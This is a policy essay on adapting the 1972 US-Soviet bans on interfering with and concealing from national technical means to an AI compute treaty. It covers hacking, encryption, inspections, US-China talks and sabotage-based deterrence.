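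## Whether an AI agreement could ban interference and concealment

Satellites can help find undeclared data centers only if the country being observed does not interfere with the satellites or hide its sites. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other, in three short paragraphs, not to do either. Two published drafts of an AI treaty copy those paragraphs closely, but the drafts also protect a kind of spying that the 1972 negotiators never had to consider.

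### The clause in two draft treaties

The draft by Scher and colleagues would bind the United States, China and any state that joined them. Under Article X, each party would use its national technical means consistently with international law. Each would also undertake "not to interfere with the National Technical Means of verification of other Parties" and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the same draft that accompanies a book on superintelligence, has almost identical wording.

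Scher and colleagues name the ABM Treaty as their model, but both versions omit its sentence that let each side keep its existing construction practices. They also define national technical means, which the US-Soviet treaties never did, as "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities" that parties use for verification.

The definition does not explain "cyber", but the word presumably includes breaking into a rival's computer networks. The drafters had reason to want this, because a satellite cannot show what the chips in a building are doing.

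### Hacking as a protected means

Leaving "national technical means" undefined worked well in 1972 because protecting too many satellites did little harm. A satellite collects light or radio signals from a distance and cannot change what it observes, but a hacker who can read the records of a training run may also be able to alter or erase them. If hacking were protected, a company that shut an intruder out of its network might be interfering with verification, and so might a government that told companies to fix the flaw the intruder had used.

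The condition about international law would not settle whether peacetime espionage over computer networks is allowed. Governments disagree about whether it is lawful, much as they once did about espionage from space, so each could accept the article and keep its own view.

The draft by Scher and colleagues makes the problem worse because Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" against a forbidden AI project, including cyber operations to sabotage it. A company that discovered a foreign intruder would have to guess whether the intruder was there to verify compliance or to destroy the company's work. Hacking might also add little to verification, since Harack and colleagues question how much it could reveal.

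If a compute agreement left "national technical means" undefined, as the 1972 agreements did, one government could claim that its hacking was protected and the other could deny it. They might discover the disagreement only after an incident. The agreement would therefore need to list what the term covers.

| Source of information | What interference could mean | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
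| Satellites | Jamming, dazzling or damaging them | Protect |
| Electricity data | Falsifying meter readings or published figures | Protect the readings that the agreement requires |
| Chip-trade intelligence | Forging sales or customs records, or punishing informants | Protect required records; cover informants separately |
| Network intrusion | Removing the intruder or repairing the flaw it used | Leave out |

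Both drafts cover informants separately. Under both, governments may not retaliate against people who report violations, non-disclosure agreements cannot be used to silence them, and other parties must offer them asylum. These terms amount to a ban on interfering with human sources. They would be hard to negotiate because each government would be agreeing in advance that its rival could shelter people who had revealed its secrets.

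The parties would have to amend a list whenever a new kind of sensor appeared. As with a list of protected satellites, they might also treat anything left off it as open to interference. But that seems a smaller risk than an agreement that could oblige companies to tolerate hackers.

### Encryption and trade secrets

The list of protected means also determines what counts as concealment, because a measure breaks the rule only if it blocks one of those means. Encryption blocks hackers but not satellite cameras, so ordinary encryption could be a violation if the definition includes "cyber". Limiting the ban to "deliberate" concealment would not help much, since AI companies encrypt their files partly to keep foreign intelligence services out.

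SALT II's rule on telemetry had a similar problem. It allowed encryption unless this impeded verification, but the two sides could not establish which readings mattered for verification without revealing what they knew. The same rule would work even less well for data centers because their traffic, unlike missile telemetry, includes customers' private records, which an operator could not responsibly leave unencrypted.

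START I offers a better model because it specified what each side had to hand over. A compute agreement could let operators encrypt everything they sent while requiring them to keep certain records for inspectors, such as how many chips each large job used and how long it ran. If a record was missing, both governments could recognise the violation without arguing about the operator's motives.

The 1972 exemption for existing practices would work badly in an AI agreement. It let the Soviet Union keep roofs over its shipyards, but a finished submarine still had to go to sea, where satellites could count it. AI companies already keep their chips indoors, encrypt their traffic and guard their training methods, and a finished model never has to appear in the open. Exempting those practices would allow most of what hides a training run. But without an exemption, as in the two drafts, a government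 could challenge a rival's ordinary computer security.

Specific rules would avoid some of this trouble, as they did for the shelters over missile silos. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding parties to split up chip clusters, or to rotate small stocks of chips among sites, to escape monitoring. Motive still matters, because a company might move chips for commercial reasons. But the requirement to give notice before moving chips from declared clusters makes an unexplained move easier to challenge.

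The drafts also restrict research that would make hiding easier. *If Anyone Builds It* would restrict research on training a model across scattered sites or on consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues would ban work on more efficient chips, partly because a data center that used them would need less electricity and be easier to conceal. SALT limited what the two sides could test and deploy, but it did not stop their engineers from studying missiles that were harder to find. A research ban would be difficult to verify. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects, but concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

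### Companies and third countries

In 1972 the American and Soviet governments owned the missile silos and the reconnaissance satellites, so each could keep its promise not to interfere or conceal by giving orders. Fujimoto and Benz point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are leading the development of AI.

The drafts' limits on training oblige each party to restrain every entity in its jurisdiction, but their bans on interference and concealment mention only the parties. If a company hid its cooling equipment without being asked to, its government could argue that it had concealed nothing itself. Extending the bans to every entity would be easy, and states have bound companies this way before. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law in 1998 to apply it to American firms. Scher and colleagues suggest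 that Washington could even take over privately owned chips if it paid compensation.

The drafts protect capabilities "employed by Parties", which might include a commercial satellite while a government is buying its pictures, but probably not while it is taking pictures for a newspaper or a research group such as Epoch AI. A government could also order its own satellite companies to stop selling pictures of its data centers, which would deprive outsiders of evidence without interfering with a foreign sensor.

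Two governments cannot bind the other countries where their companies operate. Daley illustrates the problem with an agreement between the United States and China, but says a real one would need cooperation from other countries that host chips and cloud services. Scher and colleagues describe how a company in one country might employ someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their ban on certain research would make each of those states responsible for its part, provided all three had joined.

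Taiwan is the hardest case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Taiwan has not joined. Taiwan still accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

A wider treaty would also include countries with few technical means of their own. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, some states argued during the negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty that national technical means should not be an authorised method of verification. They lost, but countries without advanced satellites might object again to a clause that mainly protects the great powers' satellites.

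Taking these problems into account, the three paragraphs might read as follows for a compute agreement.

1. Each party may check compliance with satellites and other sensors outside the other's territory, including commercial satellites whose pictures it buys. This paragraph does not protect entry into computer networks.
2. No party shall jam, blind or damage these sensors, or falsify the records that this agreement requires. Each party shall prevent companies and people under its jurisdiction from doing so.
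3. No party shall cover the cooling equipment or power connections of a data center above 10 megawatts, or allow an operator to do so. Operators may encrypt data and protect trade secrets, but shall keep the records listed in the annex.

This version is narrower than the drafts and would be easier to apply. The 10-megawatt threshold is roughly the size above which satellites can reliably identify a data center. But the third paragraph would not expose a site built underground, and the records would be useful only if inspectors could see them.

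### Why inspectors threaten more than secrecy

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that access of that kind is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would gain more by exploiting what it learned, through an attack or a military build-up, than by keeping the agreement. When no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides cannot make a deal.

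They call an agreement "closed" if each side relies on what it can find out alone, and "open" if the other side helps by admitting inspectors or supplying information. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, a closed agreement is possible when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the attempt. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance, G is the gain from success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying.

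For example, if S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, and the programme has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the other side needs at least a 33 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 20 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 88 percent. A country with enough chips can finish a forbidden training run in weeks, so a compute agreement would need very good detection. Because satellites cannot provide it, a limit on training would have to be an open agreement.

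After the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq obstructed inspections, although it had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996. The agency that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors needed access to the agency and the palaces, but the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him and could have passed them what the inspectors learned. Many American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. An AI company that refused inspectors in order to protect its training methods could likewise be suspected of hiding a violation.

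The INF Treaty is a more hopeful case. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later settled for the monitoring at Votkinsk, where the sensor did not reveal how the permitted missiles worked. Soviet leaders had decided by then that their generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. Leaders can therefore change their minds about how dangerous access is, even when they have the same secrets to protect.

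Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening at sites that civilian firms own and that hold few military secrets. Many data centers belong to civilian firms, and governments could limit the military secrets exposed there by keeping AI facilities away from sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, as Harack and colleagues advise. That would not protect commercial secrets, which in AI may also affect the military balance, because a more efficient training method would be valuable to a rival state as well as a rival company.

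### Better analysis and unwanted inference

In August 2026 Daley added that better monitoring technology could make agreement harder. The AI systems that help a monitor detect a forbidden run can also extract other information from the same data. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of when chips were out of service might show how reliable a country's computing is. The monitor could keep the data and analyse it again years later with better systems, so the country supplying the data cannot know how much it is revealing.

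Daley describes a feedback loop. A government that fears these inferences supplies less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the original fear. Something similar happened in the debate over a complete nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and opponents of the ban stressed the most favourable assumptions about how well this would work.

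Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Monitoring equipment would separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the equipment had collected, kept and passed on. The INF factory sensor did part of this by checking only a narrow fact about each missile. For compute, the equipment might report only whether a job had exceeded the agreed limit.

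Daley acknowledges that there is little evidence that this would work. Researchers have measured and reduced unwanted disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the method can withstand a determined state. Filtering also applies only to information that a country supplies under the agreement, so it cannot restrict what a rival's intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

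Daley does not discuss the difficulty this creates for the 1972 clause. A ban on interfering with satellites protects the collection of images that nobody can filter. As analysis improves, the same photograph of a data center will reveal more, and the country being photographed will have more reason to hide things. With a specific rule about what must stay visible, governments would at least know in advance what they were giving up.

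The loop is plausible, but its effect has not been measured. Better analysis might also reduce the demand for access if it let governments learn enough from a few filtered reports. Daley recommends testing such systems before formal negotiations, first through separate national or unofficial exercises. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

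### Parity and contacts between Washington and Beijing

Restraint in 1972 also depended on politics. The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal forces and had tolerated each other's satellites for about ten years. The United States and China probably tolerate each other's satellites too, but not each other's hacking, which each condemns when it catches the other doing it.

The United States and China also do not agree that they are equals in AI. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us", according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). Bessent had an obvious interest in saying so, but the belief matters even if it is wrong. Daley notes that a country which expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival. The country that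 is behind might welcome such monitoring.

Scher and colleagues would base restraint on fear of superintelligence instead of on parity. If superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the country that built it, even the country in the lead would gain from a halt. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept one.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to a Chinese spokesman quoted in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes. The talks would end a two-year freeze in direct contacts on AI safety, according to AI Safety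 in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The previous dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, helped produce an agreement that November between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the Geneva meeting stalled because the two sides sent mismatched political and technical officials.

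American analysts disagree about what to do with the opening. Brookings recommends narrow talks on shared technical risks such as cyberattacks, and would exclude export controls from the negotiations. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and wants to tighten those controls to change its position.

Some pressure for a broader agreement has come from the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, urged Washington to raise the idea with Beijing before Xi's planned visit to the United States that month. Bessent, who was due to lead the American delegation, responded coolly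 on 8 September, and reports conflicted on whether the two sides would discuss AI at all.

These contacts fall far short of the SALT talks, in which delegations negotiated texts for more than two years. But conditions can change quickly. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Rivals that already have an informal understanding may write it into a lightly monitored agreement, while those that expect deception may risk one with intensive verification. By this argument, Washington and Beijing might find it easier to agree to protect satellites than to limit training runs.

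### Threats of sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of promises. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival that tried to gain AI dominance for itself. The name recalls mutually assured destruction, and the threat is meant to deter such attempts.

A state that threatens to sabotage its rivals' large AI projects would need to know where they are, just as it would under a treaty. But a government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its data centers and blind the satellites used to find them, so the threat encourages the behaviour the 1972 clause forbids. Khrushchev made a similar complaint when he said the location of a missile base was useful only to someone planning to attack it.

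MIRI presents its draft agreement as an alternative to pre-emptive military action, but the draft keeps such action as a last resort, normally after sanctions and other pressure have failed. Under Article XII, parties may seize chips or destroy data centers, and the other parties are asked not to treat a justified attack as a provocation. Scher and colleagues also want governments to gather their chips at declared sites, partly because "Consolidated assets are easier to surveil and disable if necessary".

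A government would thus have to put its chips in known places, leave them visible and accept that a rival might lawfully destroy them. It could not count on an inspection to clear up a mistaken suspicion before an attack, because Scher and colleagues' draft lets the United States and China each veto any special inspection, even of their own sites. Under the proposal in *If Anyone Builds It*, a majority of a 15-member council could order one.

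The SALT I agreements gave neither side a right to attack the launchers it found. Each country could also leave its silos uncovered knowing that its submarines would probably survive a first strike. A country whose most important chips sit in a few large buildings has no such reserve, so it would need much stronger assurances before agreeing not to conceal them.
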